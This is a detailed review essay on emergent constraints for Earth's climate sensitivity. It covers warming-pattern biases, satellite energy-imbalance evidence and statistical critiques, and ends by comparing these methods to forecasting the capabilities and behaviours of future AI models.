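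| Study | Warming used | Models | TCR (°C, 90 per cent range) | ECS (°C, 90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta Otero | 1970–1989 to 1994–2005 | 32 CMIP5 versions | 1.67 (1.17–2.16) | 2.83 (1.72–4.12) |
| Armour and colleagues, before correction | 1981–2014 | 21 CMIP5, 38 CMIP6 | 1.6 (1.1–2.1) | 2.7 (1.5–3.9) |
| Ribes and colleagues | 1850–2019 | 22 CMIP6 | 1.84 (1.33–2.35) | 2.3–4.6 |

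The correlation with ECS in the second row is 0.68. By the √(1 − r²) rule, that leaves 73 per cent of the models' spread, so these constraints mainly lower the estimate below the models' average.

The correlation of 0.71 with TCR depends on leaving out one model. Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen excluded GFDL-ESM2G, which had the lowest TCR, at 1.07 °C, but had warmed by 0.60 °C, more than almost any other model. Including it lowers the correlation to about 0.51. They had a reasonable case for the exclusion, because the model's only historical run was probably unusual. A sister model that differs only in its ocean had warmed by 0.41 °C. But they also excluded it partly because it lay far from the fitted line, and removing points for that reason always makes a relationship look tighter.

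### Why TCR is easier to constrain than ECS

TCR and recent warming both describe a planet whose ocean is still taking up heat, so κ cancels when one is divided by the other. It does not cancel for ECS, which is F/λ. Anyone who wants ECS has to separate λ from κ, and the two approximations combine to give

ECS ≈ F × TCR/(F − κ × TCR)

With F at 3.9 and κ at 0.84, the TCR values of 1.17, 1.67 and 2.16 °C in the table's first row give ECS values of 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 °C. The TCR range extends about 0.5 °C on either side of its middle value, but the ECS range extends 1.0 °C below its middle value and 1.4 °C above it. This assumes that κ is known. If κ were 1.1, a TCR of 1.67 °C would imply an ECS of 3.2 °C instead of 2.6 °C.

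Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen found the same thing with a two-layer model of the ocean. Varying the heat flow into the deep layer hardly affected the relationship between past warming and TCR, but it shifted the relationship with ECS enough to cover nearly all the CMIP5 models. Ribes and colleagues also advise caution about their ECS range, because estimating it means extrapolating far beyond any climate in the temperature record.

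### Pollution and natural swings

Starting in 1970 reduces the aerosol problem but does not remove it. Aerosol emissions have shifted from the lands around the North Atlantic towards East Asia and the tropics, where the same amount of particles spreads over a larger, sunnier area and may reflect more light. Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta Otero therefore assumes that aerosol cooling increased slightly. Without that increase, the simple energy-budget estimate of TCR would be 12 per cent lower.

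The 2019 paper also tested whether strong aerosol cooling could hide a high sensitivity. It used a version of the MPI-ESM1.2 model altered to have an ECS of 4.8 °C and a TCR of 2.3 °C. With the usual aerosol cooling of about 0.6 watts per square metre, the altered model warmed faster than Earth did from 1960 on. Doubling the cooling brought the warming since the 1970s and over the whole century into line with observations, but made the model too cold on average between 1940 and 2000. Tripling it made the match worse. So, at least in this model, aerosols can hide a high sensitivity more easily in a single warming trend than in the full temperature curve.

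Natural variability is another source of error, because Earth has had only one history. In 100 runs of an earlier MPI model that differ only in their random weather, the warming averaged 0.35 °C with a standard deviation of 0.07 °C. A chance deviation of that size in Earth's observed warming would change the estimate of TCR by about 0.3 °C.

Researchers have tried to subtract natural swings from the record, but their corrections move the results in opposite directions. When Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta Otero removed the effect of slow temperature cycles in the Atlantic and Pacific, the estimates fell to 1.48 °C for TCR and 2.14 °C for ECS. Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta Otero did not adopt these values, because the Atlantic shift also appears in most models' historical runs, which suggests that outside forcing caused it. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* takes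 into account the temperature trend in the eastern tropical Pacific and raises the projections. It uses warming from 1970 to 2022, partly because this period correlated most strongly with future warming. That choice is open to the objection Annan raised about the 55-year windows in the variability constraint.

### Where the ocean warmed

In *New study determines Earth's climate sensitivity from recent global warming*, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology announced that the 2019 work could rule out the very high sensitivities of a few models. But the paper itself warned that its upper limit on ECS might be too low if the geographical pattern of warming had held back real temperatures more than it does in the models.

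The pattern of warming matters because a degree of warming has different effects in different places. In the western tropical Pacific, warm water heats the air high above it, and that heat spreads across the tropics and escapes easily to space. The warmer air aloft also strengthens the inversion over the cooler eastern Pacific, which helps low clouds form there. Warming in the eastern Pacific itself breaks up low clouds and lets in more sunlight. The Southern Ocean also strongly amplifies warming. From 1981 to 2014 the western Pacific warmed a lot, while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled. CMIP5 and CMIP6 models generally show more even warming, slightly stronger in the eastern Pacific.

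Armour and colleagues measured how this difference affects the constraint. For each of the eight models with the necessary output, they calculated λ from 1981–2014 alone and divided the forcing from doubled CO2 by it. This gives the model's recent effective sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling if the feedbacks of those years persisted.

In the models' historical runs, recent effective sensitivity was close to ECS and usually slightly lower. It accounted for 61 per cent of the variance in warming rates across all the runs, and the runs with values near 2 °C warmed about as fast as Earth did, at 0.18 °C per decade. The emergent relationship exists because recent warming depends on recent feedbacks, which resemble the long-term feedbacks in these models. They are similar because the modelled ocean warms in much the same pattern over both periods.

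The team then used runs of the same eight atmosphere models with the observed sea temperatures and sea ice imposed on them, so that only the warming pattern changed and the physics stayed the same. Recent effective sensitivity now averaged 2.1 °C (range 1.3 to 3.2 °C), close to the 2.0 °C that another group had derived from satellite and temperature data. It hardly changed in the three models with low ECS, but fell substantially in the other five because their clouds strongly amplify temperature changes in the regions where the real ocean cooled.

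Suppose forcing grows by 0.5 watts per square metre per decade and κ is 0.84. A model with an ECS of 3.0 °C (λ = 1.3) then warms by 0.23 °C per decade, and one with an ECS of 4.9 °C (λ = 0.8) by 0.30 °C. If the observed pattern temporarily raises λ to 1.95 in both models, each warms by 0.18 °C per decade. Anyone who took that λ to be permanent would infer an ECS of 2.0 °C for both.

Armour and colleagues used the relationship between recent effective sensitivity and warming to estimate how fast each of the eight models would have warmed with the observed pattern. The correction averaged −0.09 °C per decade, and a second method gave −0.05 °C per decade. With either correction, all eight models warmed at near the observed rate, and little correlation remained between warming and ECS. The results for TCR were similar.

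These corrected rates are inferences, since the models did not produce the observed pattern on their own. As a check, the team used two sets of runs that pushed one full model, CESM1-CAM5, towards that pattern. One set forced the winds south of 40°S to follow observations, and the other added Antarctic meltwater, which CMIP historical runs leave out. Both lowered the effective sensitivity and slowed the warming. A further check with a two-layer energy-balance model is weaker, because the team set its recent effective sensitivity to the observed value in every case, which nearly guaranteed similar warming rates.

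The main gap is that nobody has yet shown that a full model with an ECS above 4 °C can produce the observed ocean pattern and therefore warm slowly. If no such model can, the pattern would be evidence against high sensitivity. But Armour and colleagues cite some studies that suggest the opposite, in which models reproduce the eastern Pacific cooling better when their subtropical clouds amplify warming more.

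It is also unclear how long the pattern will last. It may be an extreme natural swing, or the models may poorly simulate the effects of ozone loss, aerosols or meltwater, or the Pacific's response to CO2. If the pattern continued through the century, effective sensitivity would stay near 2 °C and warming would be near the low end of the IPCC's projections. If the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean start to warm faster, as models and evidence from past climates suggest they will, global warming will speed up.

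### An error that leaves no scatter

The pattern error was hard to see because all the usual diagnostics compare models with each other. In the example of the six imaginary models, a process missing from all of them shifted the estimate without changing the correlation or the scatter. An error in x shared by all the models has the same effect. If every model in the tight example overestimated x by one unit, correcting them would raise the estimate from 3.66 to 4.18 °C, and the correlation would stay the same.

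The real case is worse because the error is larger in the more sensitive models, which spreads the points out along the line and makes the relationship look stronger. More models would not have helped, because they would only have reduced the uncertainty in the slope of a line that did not apply to Earth.

Constraints based on past warming have a sound physical basis and gave similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6. But checking them in a new generation of models could not reveal the problem with the Pacific and the Southern Ocean, because both generations share it.

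Even a careful test inside the ensemble has this limitation. Ribes and colleagues treated the simulated past from each of 66 model runs as if it were the real temperature record, and used the other models to predict that run's warming at the end of the century. Their 90 per cent ranges contained the run's actual warming 86 per cent of the time, or 91 per cent when each model counted equally. This is good evidence that their statistics work, but the stand-in for Earth was always a model, with a model's pattern of ocean warming.

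The error could be found only by comparing the models with observations of something other than the global average. In its 2021 report, the IPCC noted the mismatch in patterns and judged it more likely than not that these constraints were biased low, but it made no correction because nobody had measured the bias. According to Armour and colleagues, the IPCC relied on these constraints for its upper limits on both ECS and TCR, and the upper limit on TCR is now particularly poorly supported. A separate assessment in 2020 also reached an ECS range of about 2–5 °C, but it did not use emergent constraints based on recent warming, so the pattern error in those constraints does not affect it. Its evidence against high values came largely from ancient climates and from the physics of feedbacks.

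### Sunlight in and heat out

Another measure of recent change is the energy imbalance N, which a set of satellite instruments called CERES has tracked since the start of the century. The imbalance is growing, and a 2025 paper by Mauritsen and colleagues found it to be almost double what climate models had predicted, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine.

The trend in N is of little use by itself. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) found no clear relationship between this trend and ECS in CMIP6. Splitting the trend into absorbed sunlight and emitted heat was more informative. As a sensitive model warms, it loses cloud, snow and ice and so absorbs much more sunlight. It also warms faster and so emits much more heat, which partly cancels the extra sunlight. For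 example, one model might absorb an extra 0.7 watts per square metre of sunlight per decade and emit an extra 0.4 as heat, while another absorbs an extra 0.3 and emits no extra heat. Both have the same trend in N, but the first is probably more sensitive.

From 2001 to 2023, CERES recorded large trends in both parts. Models with an ECS below 2.5 °C simulated very weak trends, and every model with an ECS of 2.93 °C or less fell outside the satellite range. The 2.93 °C cutoff depends on which models happen to exist, so it should not be read as a lower limit on the real ECS. Myhre and colleagues conclude only that an ECS as low as 2.5 °C is unlikely.

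They considered two ways the low-sensitivity models might still be right. If the models had missed part of the recent decline in aerosols, Earth would be absorbing extra sunlight for a reason unrelated to sensitivity. But the models would have had to underestimate the aerosol trend by at least half for one with an ECS of 2.5 °C to match CERES. The models might also have simulated the wrong pattern of ocean temperatures. Imposing the observed sea temperatures brought the low-sensitivity model NorESM2 closer to the satellite data, but it still fell well short.

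The comparison with CERES is a strong argument against low sensitivity, though an error shared by all the models could affect it too. For each degree of warming, CERES shows a larger increase in absorbed sunlight than any CMIP6 model. The high-sensitivity models come closest, but their increase is still too small. Whatever process all the models lack might also explain part of the gap between CERES and the low-sensitivity models.

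Gyuleva and colleagues used the split to constrain TCR. The models' trends in sunlight and heat lie close to a line when plotted against each other, perhaps because modellers tune the net imbalance. The team used each model's position along that line as x. They also built a constraint from surface warming, with data up to 2024, and gave each family of related models equal weight. To account for the ocean pattern, they trained a statistical filter on climate models to estimate how much natural variability had affected the global trend, and removed that effect from the observations. They estimated that the pattern had been cooling the planet in recent decades.

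Their revised range for TCR is 1.9–2.6 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2–2.4 °C. This raises the midpoint by 25 per cent, from 1.8 to 2.25 °C. When the team uses only the years since 2001, temperature and the energy imbalance both support the higher values, so the earlier conflict between them largely disappears.

The new range is narrower than the evidence seems to justify. It comes from 24 years of satellite data, and the filter's estimate of natural variability comes from the same models that fail to reproduce the observed pattern. Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes variability caused some of the mismatch. If a systematic error in the models caused all of it, removing variability would not repair the relationship. The direction of the change is easier to believe than its size, because studies using different methods support it. Armour and colleagues weaken the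 case against high sensitivity, and Myhre and colleagues strengthen the case against low sensitivity.

The satellite record may be more useful for nearer-term questions. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* (2026) uses it to estimate when the planet's rate of heat gain could start to fall, and finds that this is very unlikely before the early 2040s, even with low emissions. That is more than ten years later than earlier estimates.

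### Better models with a worse history

In *The calibration deficit* (November 2026), Peter Cox, Venkatramani Balaji and five colleagues report that the latest climate models generally reproduce the historical record of global warming less faithfully than the previous generation did, although they are more complex and reproduce aspects of today's climate better. An earlier paper, *Suppressed Late-20th Century Warming in CMIP6 Models Explained by Forcing* (2021), examined one part of this problem: CMIP6 models warmed too little between about 1960 and 2000.

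Cox, Balaji and their colleagues suggest that methods for calibrating climate models, which means adjusting their uncertain settings, have not kept up with the models' complexity. This is a hypothesis, and errors in aerosol cooling or ocean patterns could also produce a poor fit. The researchers propose using machine learning to choose the settings while leaving the projections to physics-based models.

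If they are right, some models miss the observed trend because of poorly chosen settings, so a bad fit is weaker evidence against a model's sensitivity than the trend constraints assume. Better calibration would bring back the problem with tuned models, because if every model matched the temperature record, past warming could no longer distinguish between them. Using the record again to narrow the range of sensitivities would count the same evidence twice.

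## How much weight can a constrained range bear?

Estimates of ECS from past warming were probably too low because the models shared an error in the pattern of ocean warming, and the published error bars did not reflect this error. Other constraints could fail in the same way. A constrained range describes how far off the estimate would typically be if Earth were another climate model, so how reliable it is depends on how far Earth differs from the models.

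### Earth as one more model

Treating Earth as one more model in a textbook regression assumes that each model's departure from the line is an independent draw from one bell curve, and that Earth's departure is another draw from that curve. In *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, Williamson and Sansom (2019) find this indefensible. (The first author is Daniel Williamson, who did not write the 2020 review.) Climate models are deterministic, so the only randomness in their output comes from the weather they start with, and with only one Earth, it is unclear what a frequency distribution for its ECS would mean.

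A weaker assumption, called exchangeability, leads to the same arithmetic. Suppose you see the x values of 17 points, 16 models and Earth, without being told which is which, and you guess each y from the line. You are treating Earth and the models as exchangeable if learning which point is Earth would not change your guess about it or your confidence in that guess. If you know that all the models leave out a process that affects y, learning which point is Earth should change at least your confidence. Williamson and Sansom conclude that a single acknowledged bias or missing process is enough to show that the standard range is too narrow.

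### Adding the gap between models and reality

The proposed remedy is to allow Earth's regression line to differ from the models'. Its intercept and slope are centred on the models' values, but with extra uncertainty, and the scatter around it can also differ. Setting all the extra terms to zero gives the standard method.

Earth gives only one point, so it is not obvious what a line for Earth means. Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining successive generations of better models, each with a large ensemble. The slope would change as modellers added missing processes and corrected badly represented ones, and the real slope is the value it would eventually settle at.

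A researcher sets the size of the extra terms by stating, on the IPCC's verbal scale, how confident they are that the relationship holds in reality. For the constraint based on temperature variability, the models give a slope of 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.6. Someone who thinks it "very likely" (90 per cent) that the constraint is real allows a 5 per cent chance that the true slope is zero or negative. On a bell curve, zero is then about 1.64 standard deviations below the centre, so the total standard deviation must be about 7.3. The extra term is √(7.3² − 2.6²) = 6.8, much larger than the 2.6 from the models. The researcher uses similar rules to set the extra terms for the intercept and the scatter.

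The table gives their 66 per cent ranges for ECS from CMIP5 models, rounded to a tenth of a degree.

| Constraint | Standard method | Virtually certain (99%) | Very likely (90%) | Likely (66%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 2.2–3.4 | 2.2–3.4 | 2.1–3.5 | 1.8–3.8 |
| Sherwood, sum of S and D | 3.6–5.0 | 3.4–5.2 | 3.2–5.5 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Brient and Schneider | 3.1–4.3 | 3.1–4.4 | 2.9–4.6 | 2.5–4.9 |
| Tian rain | 2.7–4.1 | 2.7–4.2 | 2.6–4.3 | 2.3–4.5 |
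| Zhai | 2.5–4.3 | 2.5–4.3 | 2.5–4.3 | 2.5–4.4 |

For someone nearly sure of the physics, the ranges hardly change. But at the "likely" level, Cox's range is 1.7 times as wide as the standard one and Sherwood's is 2.4 times as wide, while Zhai's is almost the same. The three probably differ partly because an error in the slope matters more the further the measurement lies from the models' average, and the real value of Sherwood's D is near the top of the models' range.

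The tails grow faster than the middle. Cox and colleagues originally gave a 95 per cent range of 1.6–4.0 °C. That range widens to 0.2–5.4 °C at the "likely" confidence level, and to −0.5 to 6.0 °C at 50 per cent confidence. A negative ECS would mean that extra CO2 cools the planet, so the bell curves are clearly a poor description that far out.

The method's central estimate also stays the same however little confidence the researcher has in the constraint, as Williamson and Sansom themselves point out. Sherwood's range is centred on about 4.3 °C in every column. But someone who saw a one-in-three chance that a constraint was uninformative would normally move their estimate part of the way back towards what they believed without it, say 3 °C. This is one reason Williamson and Sansom oppose using the method on constraints found by data mining, even at a low confidence level.

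CMIP6 was the next step in the imagined series of generations, so it gives a rough check on which column was closest. When Schlund and colleagues recomputed the Cox constraint with the newer models, the central estimate was 3.71 °C, which is outside the standard and "very likely" ranges and just inside the "likely" one. The new central estimates for the other four constraints were inside their standard ranges, except for Brient and Schneider's, which was almost exactly at the edge. However, most of the relationships had weakened, and a researcher who had been "virtually certain" of the Cox constraint would have allowed only a 1 in 200 chance of a slope at or below zero.

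### A correlation that is strong because the models are too simple

Extra terms of this kind allow for the possibility that Earth differs from the models, but they don't identify what might cause the difference. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, describe one possible cause, an oversimplification that all the models share and that itself creates the relationship.

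Constraints are easy to find in perturbed-parameter ensembles, where every member is the same model with different settings, because the observable quantity and the predicted one both depend on the same few settings. One early constraint on ECS came from an ensemble large enough to make the relationship statistically solid, but it failed to predict the sensitivities of the CMIP models. A multi-model ensemble can have the same problem if many institutions use nearly the same rule for some process.

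The example uses two very simple climate models. The first is the one-box model, C dT/dt = F − λT. The second adds a deep ocean that slowly takes up heat from the surface. Each model has 50 versions with different settings. All of them receive the same forcing, which grows by 0.05 watts per square metre a year for 140 years, with some random variation, and then stays level for another 140. The settings were adjusted so that both sets warm by similar amounts in the first 140 years.

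A researcher might want to predict the warming in year 280 from the warming in year 70. The two are closely related in the one-box models, but much less so in the models with a deep ocean. To see why, using simplified numbers, suppose the forcing is 3.5 watts per square metre in year 70 and 7 from year 140 on. A one-box model adjusts within a decade or two, so its warming is about 3.5/λ in year 70 and twice that, 7/λ, in year 280. If the measured warming in year 70 is 1.8 °C, the constraint gives 3.6 °C for year 280, with almost no scatter.

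With a deep ocean, the warming in year 70 is about 3.5/(λ + κ), where κ is the ocean's heat uptake. A warming of 1.8 °C now requires λ + κ to be 1.94, and many pairs of values add up to that. If λ is 1.3 and κ is 0.64, the planet eventually warms by 5.4 °C. If λ is 0.8 and κ is 1.14, it eventually warms by 8.8 °C. Both pairs give the same warming in year 70, but by year 280 the two planets' temperatures differ, although both are still warming.

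The one-box models give a nearly perfect line because they have no deep ocean. A researcher with only these models would have a sound physical explanation for the line, and would probably take the line's strength as evidence for that explanation. A one-box model needs a λ of 1.94 to match the observed warming of 1.8 °C in year 70, so fitting it to that warming makes it too insensitive. Knowing the real λ would not help either. If it were 1.3, the one-box models would predict 5.4 °C of warming by year 140, but the real planet in this example, with κ at 0.64, would have warmed by about 3.6 °C.

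Sanderson and colleagues also tried a variability measure like Ψ. It predicted the warming well in the one-box models, but had little or no correlation with the warming in year 280 in the models with a deep ocean. Cox's group, by contrast, found that Ψ still works in a two-box model with settings typical of CMIP5. The results need not conflict, because Sanderson and colleagues varied all five settings of the deep-ocean model separately and predicted the warming in a particular year, not ECS. Their result still shows how much a constraint can depend on which properties vary in an ensemble.

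Every CMIP climate model has a deep ocean, so the example shows what could go wrong but not how often it does. Sanderson and colleagues give a more realistic case from the carbon cycle. Many CMIP models use similar rules for how fast soil releases carbon as it warms. A well-known constraint uses how strongly CO2 growth responds to tropical temperature from year to year to estimate how much carbon tropical land will lose under warming. In CMIP5, the soil rule largely determined both quantities, so the constraint may have done little more than calibrate that rule.

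They find points both for and against Sherwood's mixing constraint. CMIP5 models represent the lowest layer of the atmosphere in many different ways, which makes it less likely that a shared rule produced the correlation. But the constraint works less well in some perturbed-parameter ensembles, where deep storms or mid-level clouds are the main source of disagreement about ECS. Low clouds may have dominated the disagreement in CMIP5 partly because its models did not vary enough in other respects.

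They divide constraints into three groups by how exposed they are to error. Some extend an existing trend, such as using past warming to predict future warming. These depend least on the models' inner workings, provided the trend continues for the same reasons. Others isolate a single process, such as low-cloud mixing, and ignore errors in everything else. The most exposed use the response to one kind of disturbance to predict the response to another, as Ψ does. The grouping is useful for finding weak points but is a poor ranking of reliability. The past-warming constraint belongs mostly to the group that should be safest, yet it had the warming-pattern error. The snow constraint uses seasonal changes as a stand-in for changes in CO2, which should make it one of the most exposed, yet it has held up best.

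Sanderson and colleagues concede that someone could always imagine a more complete model, so their objection would apply to any constraint in any generation of models. The objection is stronger when a critic can name the missing process and show that it would change the relationship.

### Putting two constraints together

If no single constraint is reliable, an obvious response is to combine several. Suppose one gives an ECS of 3.0 ± 0.6 °C and another gives 4.0 ± 0.6 °C. The errors are equal, so the best combined estimate is the plain average, 3.5 °C. If σ is the error of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the error of the average is

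σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the result is 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.42 °C. If their correlation is 0.8, the result is 0.6 × √0.9 = 0.57 °C, so the second constraint adds almost nothing. Two constraints on the same low clouds, tested on the same models with the same satellite data, could easily have errors that strongly correlated.

Overlap also changes how we should read the gap between the two estimates, which should typically be about σ × √(2(1 − ρ)). For independent errors that is 0.85 °C, so a gap of 1 °C is unremarkable. With a correlation of 0.8 it is only 0.38 °C, and a gap of 1 °C or more should happen less than one time in a hundred. Such a gap would probably mean something is wrong with at least one constraint, and averaging them into 3.5 ± 0.57 °C would hide the problem.

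The correlation is hard to estimate reliably. Researchers can check whether models that lie above the first line also tend to lie above the second, but this check relies on the same few dozen related models. It also can't detect an error that all the models share, which would shift both estimates together. *Combining Emergent Constraints for Climate Sensitivity* (Bretherton and Caldwell, 2020) was a first attempt at a formal method, which requires estimating, among other things, how independent the constraints are.

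Some researchers doubt that published ranges should be combined. Williamson and Sansom note that the Cox constraint favours a low ECS and Sherwood's a high one, and that each range depends on a separate judgement about how Earth relates to the models. They think combining the ranges would give an honest survey of scientists' opinions but not an objective estimate of ECS. Hall and colleagues go further and treat a contradiction between two constraints as a sign that neither is confirmed. If each observable is tied to a different feedback, Hall and colleagues would use it to constrain only that feedback and drop the competing estimates of ECS.

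### One assessment set them aside and another used them

Assessments of climate sensitivity have to decide how much weight to give this evidence. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed. Its lead author, Steven Sherwood, had proposed the mixing constraint six years earlier, but the team left constraints like it out of their main calculation.

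Seventeen constraints based on today's climate, recomputed with the combined CMIP3 and CMIP5 models, gave central estimates of ECS from 2.8 to 4.2 °C. The constraints were then used to estimate λ, which is closer to what the observables could plausibly measure. The average was 1.01 watts per square metre per degree, and dropping the constraints that had failed the checks by Caldwell's team changed it by no more than 0.05. The evidence on individual feedbacks had added up to a λ of 1.30. A lower λ means more warming, so the constraints pointed to a somewhat more sensitive climate.

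They set the error at 0.6, about 40 per cent more than the error from the individual feedbacks. The scatter around the fitted lines would have given a smaller error, but they chose a larger one for three reasons. Researchers may have adjusted their observables, knowingly or not, until the correlation looked good. The method assumes that the models are complete and unbiased in every other respect that matters for λ. And few of the proposed mechanisms had been verified. With F at 3.9, one standard deviation either side of 1.01 corresponds to an ECS between 2.4 °C and 9.5 °C, so this evidence helps to rule out low sensitivities but does very little to rule out high ones.

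Sherwood and colleagues used the result only in a side calculation to see how much difference it could make. They explained that many of the constraints were unconfirmed, that some relied on the same models and satellite data as the feedback evidence, and that their method of combining the 17 was improvised. A rough calculation suggests that leaving the result out of the main estimate made little difference. If the two values of λ were independent, weighting each by its precision would give 1.20 ± 0.35, and the central ECS would rise from 3.0 to about 3.25 °C. Including the evidence from past warming and ancient climates would reduce that increase.

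The IPCC's 2021 report made the opposite choice and counted emergent constraints as a line of evidence in their own right. It drew only one-sided limits on ECS from the instrumental record and from ancient climates, but two-sided ranges from the other lines of evidence. This mattered most at the upper end of the range, because the evidence from forcing and feedbacks alone allowed values up to 7.7 °C. The report did not use the CMIP6 models' own sensitivities directly as evidence, but they still had an indirect influence because an emergent constraint depends on a relationship fitted across such models.

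Despite the different treatment, the two assessments reached similar ranges. The 2020 assessment gave a 66 per cent range of 2.6–3.9 °C, or 2.3–4.5 °C after allowing for other reasonable assumptions, and the IPCC's likely range was 2.5–4 °C. This suggests that the central range for ECS no longer depends much on emergent constraints, although the IPCC's upper limits may. The agreement does not confirm either range, because the two assessments drew on much of the same evidence.

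### Whether to wait for confirmation

Hall and colleagues want constraints to gain influence in stages. A "proposed" constraint has a strong correlation and little else, and they put Tian's link between tropical rain and ECS in this category. A constraint moves towards "confirmed" as researchers find a plausible mechanism, then show that the mechanism operates in the models and that the constraint holds in an ensemble that wasn't used to find it. Researchers can verify a mechanism by tracing each step in model output or by deriving the relationship from simplified equations. Later work can also demote a constraint, and Hall's team doubts that any will ever be completely confirmed.

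One of their examples concerns clouds outside the tropics, which brighten as temperature rises in CMIP5 models. The strength of this effect in today's climate predicts its strength under warming. The proposed explanation, that these clouds change from ice to liquid as they warm, was at first only plausible, but later studies showed that it held in the models. It helped that the same process was involved in both today's effect and the effect under warming, which is not the case for constraints on ECS.

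Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the stages do not protect against errors that all the models share. They count it in the tropical carbon constraint's favour that it was as strong in CMIP5 as in the ensemble where researchers found it. But Sanderson and colleagues point out that a shared simplification can survive several generations of models, and the soil rule may be one that did.

Confirmation can take years, and governments are making decisions about climate change now. Hall and colleagues therefore think it would be wrong to ignore partly confirmed constraints, as long as researchers attach a probability that reflects how much has been confirmed. Their best example is Arctic sea ice. When the IPCC was drafting its 2013 report, summer ice had shrunk more slowly in most CMIP3 models than in satellite observations. Across the models, four properties of today's ice, including its extent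 and recent trend, were related to the year when summer ice disappeared. Nobody had verified the mechanisms or worked out how the four properties overlapped. The IPCC still favored models that were realistic in all four, and concluded that a nearly ice-free September before mid-century was likely with high emissions. The CMIP5 average would have put it about two decades later.

Williamson and colleagues are the most confident defenders, and think emergent constraints can appropriately "substantially underpin" decisions about adaptation and emissions, provided they are reliable. In *Emergent Constraints on Climate-Carbon Cycle Feedbacks* (2019), Cox values them for drawing more from an ensemble than its separate models can offer, but accepts that data mining and systematic model errors can lead to spurious conclusions. Sanderson and colleagues agree that constraints are useful, but mainly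 for showing which processes make the models disagree. They would treat a strong constraint partly as a warning that the models may be too alike, and would not use it by itself to narrow a projection.

The two sides agree on most of the dangers and differ mainly over what to publish until a constraint is confirmed. The sea-ice case is persuasive because the alternative was an ensemble average with a known bias in the quantity at issue. ECS can be estimated from other evidence, such as individual feedbacks and ancient climates, so leaving out an unconfirmed constraint does much less harm.

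Critics also object to the method's assumption of linearity. *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* (2025), for instance, lists it among the method's problems. Williamson and Sansom are less worried, because a straight line can fairly summarize what we know about a nonlinear relationship, as long as we have no good reason to expect it to curve in a particular direction.

### Judging a constraint by its predictions

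Nowack and Watson-Parris take their standard from machine learning, where a relationship must show predictive skill on data not used to build it. An ordinary emergent constraint is hard to test this way because it has one data point per climate model, typically 10 to 60 in total, and a new batch arrives only every several years.

They favour a different method, called controlling-factor analysis, which learns from changes over time within each model. To study clouds, a researcher uses decades of monthly data from one model to fit a function that predicts the clouds' effect on the energy balance from surroundings such as sea temperature. The researcher tests the function first on months left out of the fit, and then on the same model's run with quadrupled CO2, which is harder because the function has to predict the changed clouds from the changed surroundings. If it succeeds in most models,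 the relationship probably doesn't depend much on the state of the climate. The researcher then fits the same kind of function to satellite data and applies it to the changes in surroundings that each model projects. The final range includes the errors from the quadrupled-CO2 test.

Ceppi and Nowack did this for the global cloud feedback in 2021. For each location, they predicted the clouds' effect from patterns of surface temperature and atmospheric stability across a surrounding region spanning 105° of longitude and 55° of latitude. To avoid overfitting with so many predictors, they used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Across 52 CMIP models, the predicted and actual cloud feedbacks had a correlation of 0.87. This correlation differs in kind from those in emergent constraints, because Ceppi and Nowack fitted the functions without using the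 models' responses to quadrupled CO2.

The test can also expose a bad function. Nowack and colleagues tried to predict water vapour in the stratosphere from temperatures around its lower boundary. A straight-line relationship learned from the recent past failed under quadrupled CO2. Predicting the logarithm of the water vapour worked much better, which makes physical sense because the amount of vapour air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature. An emergent constraint based on a straight line through a few dozen models might never have revealed the problem.

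The method still depends on models in two ways. First, researchers have to use models to test whether a relationship holds under strong warming. If every model omits some change in how clouds behave in a hotter climate, the functions will pass the test and still be wrong about Earth. Second, satellite data show only how clouds respond to their surroundings, so the future surroundings have to come from models. Nowack and Watson-Parris acknowledge that current versions of the method do not reduce this second uncertainty. The most important surrounding condition for clouds is the pattern of surface temperature, and modeled patterns have differed from those observed in the Pacific and Southern Ocean over the past four decades.

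## Can today's AI models play the part of the climate ensemble?

Nowack and Watson-Parris applied a testing standard from machine learning to climate projections. People who forecast AI could borrow from climate science in turn, because their problem looks similar. They can measure how present AI models behave, and they want to know how future systems will behave before anyone can test them. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* similarly describes a major goal of its alignment research as predicting how prone models are to dangerous behaviour before that behaviour occurs.

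Few people have compared the two forecasting problems. When Williamson and colleagues looked in 2020 for similar methods outside climate science, they found examples in weather forecasting, cosmology and economics, but mentioned none in AI. Essays comparing AI with climate change, such as *Notes from the other existential risk*, tend to discuss how people argue over the two risks rather than how to project them. The case for applying the climate lessons to AI is therefore an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely the two problems match.

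### Across models, or forward in time

There are two ways to get from present models to future ones, and they can fail separately.

One is to compare many models and relate a score that is easy to get now to a behaviour that matters later. This is the closest relative of an emergent constraint. The best-developed version concerns abilities, and it comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which starts from the hypothesis that a few underlying capabilities determine how well a language model does on most tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the procedure. The researchers collected 7 test scores for 77 models and reduced them to three numbers per model, the combinations of scores along which the models differed most. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score on another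 task:

score = σ(α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃)

Here s₁ to s₃ are a model's three capability numbers, α and the βs are fitted constants, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The other way is to follow one quantity over time, or as developers use more computing power, and extend the curve. Within a family of models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training adds roughly the same amount to the capability numbers. A forecaster can extend this trend to a model that nobody has trained or measured, but must assume that the trend will continue. A new training method could break either the trend or the relationship between score and behaviour while leaving the other intact.

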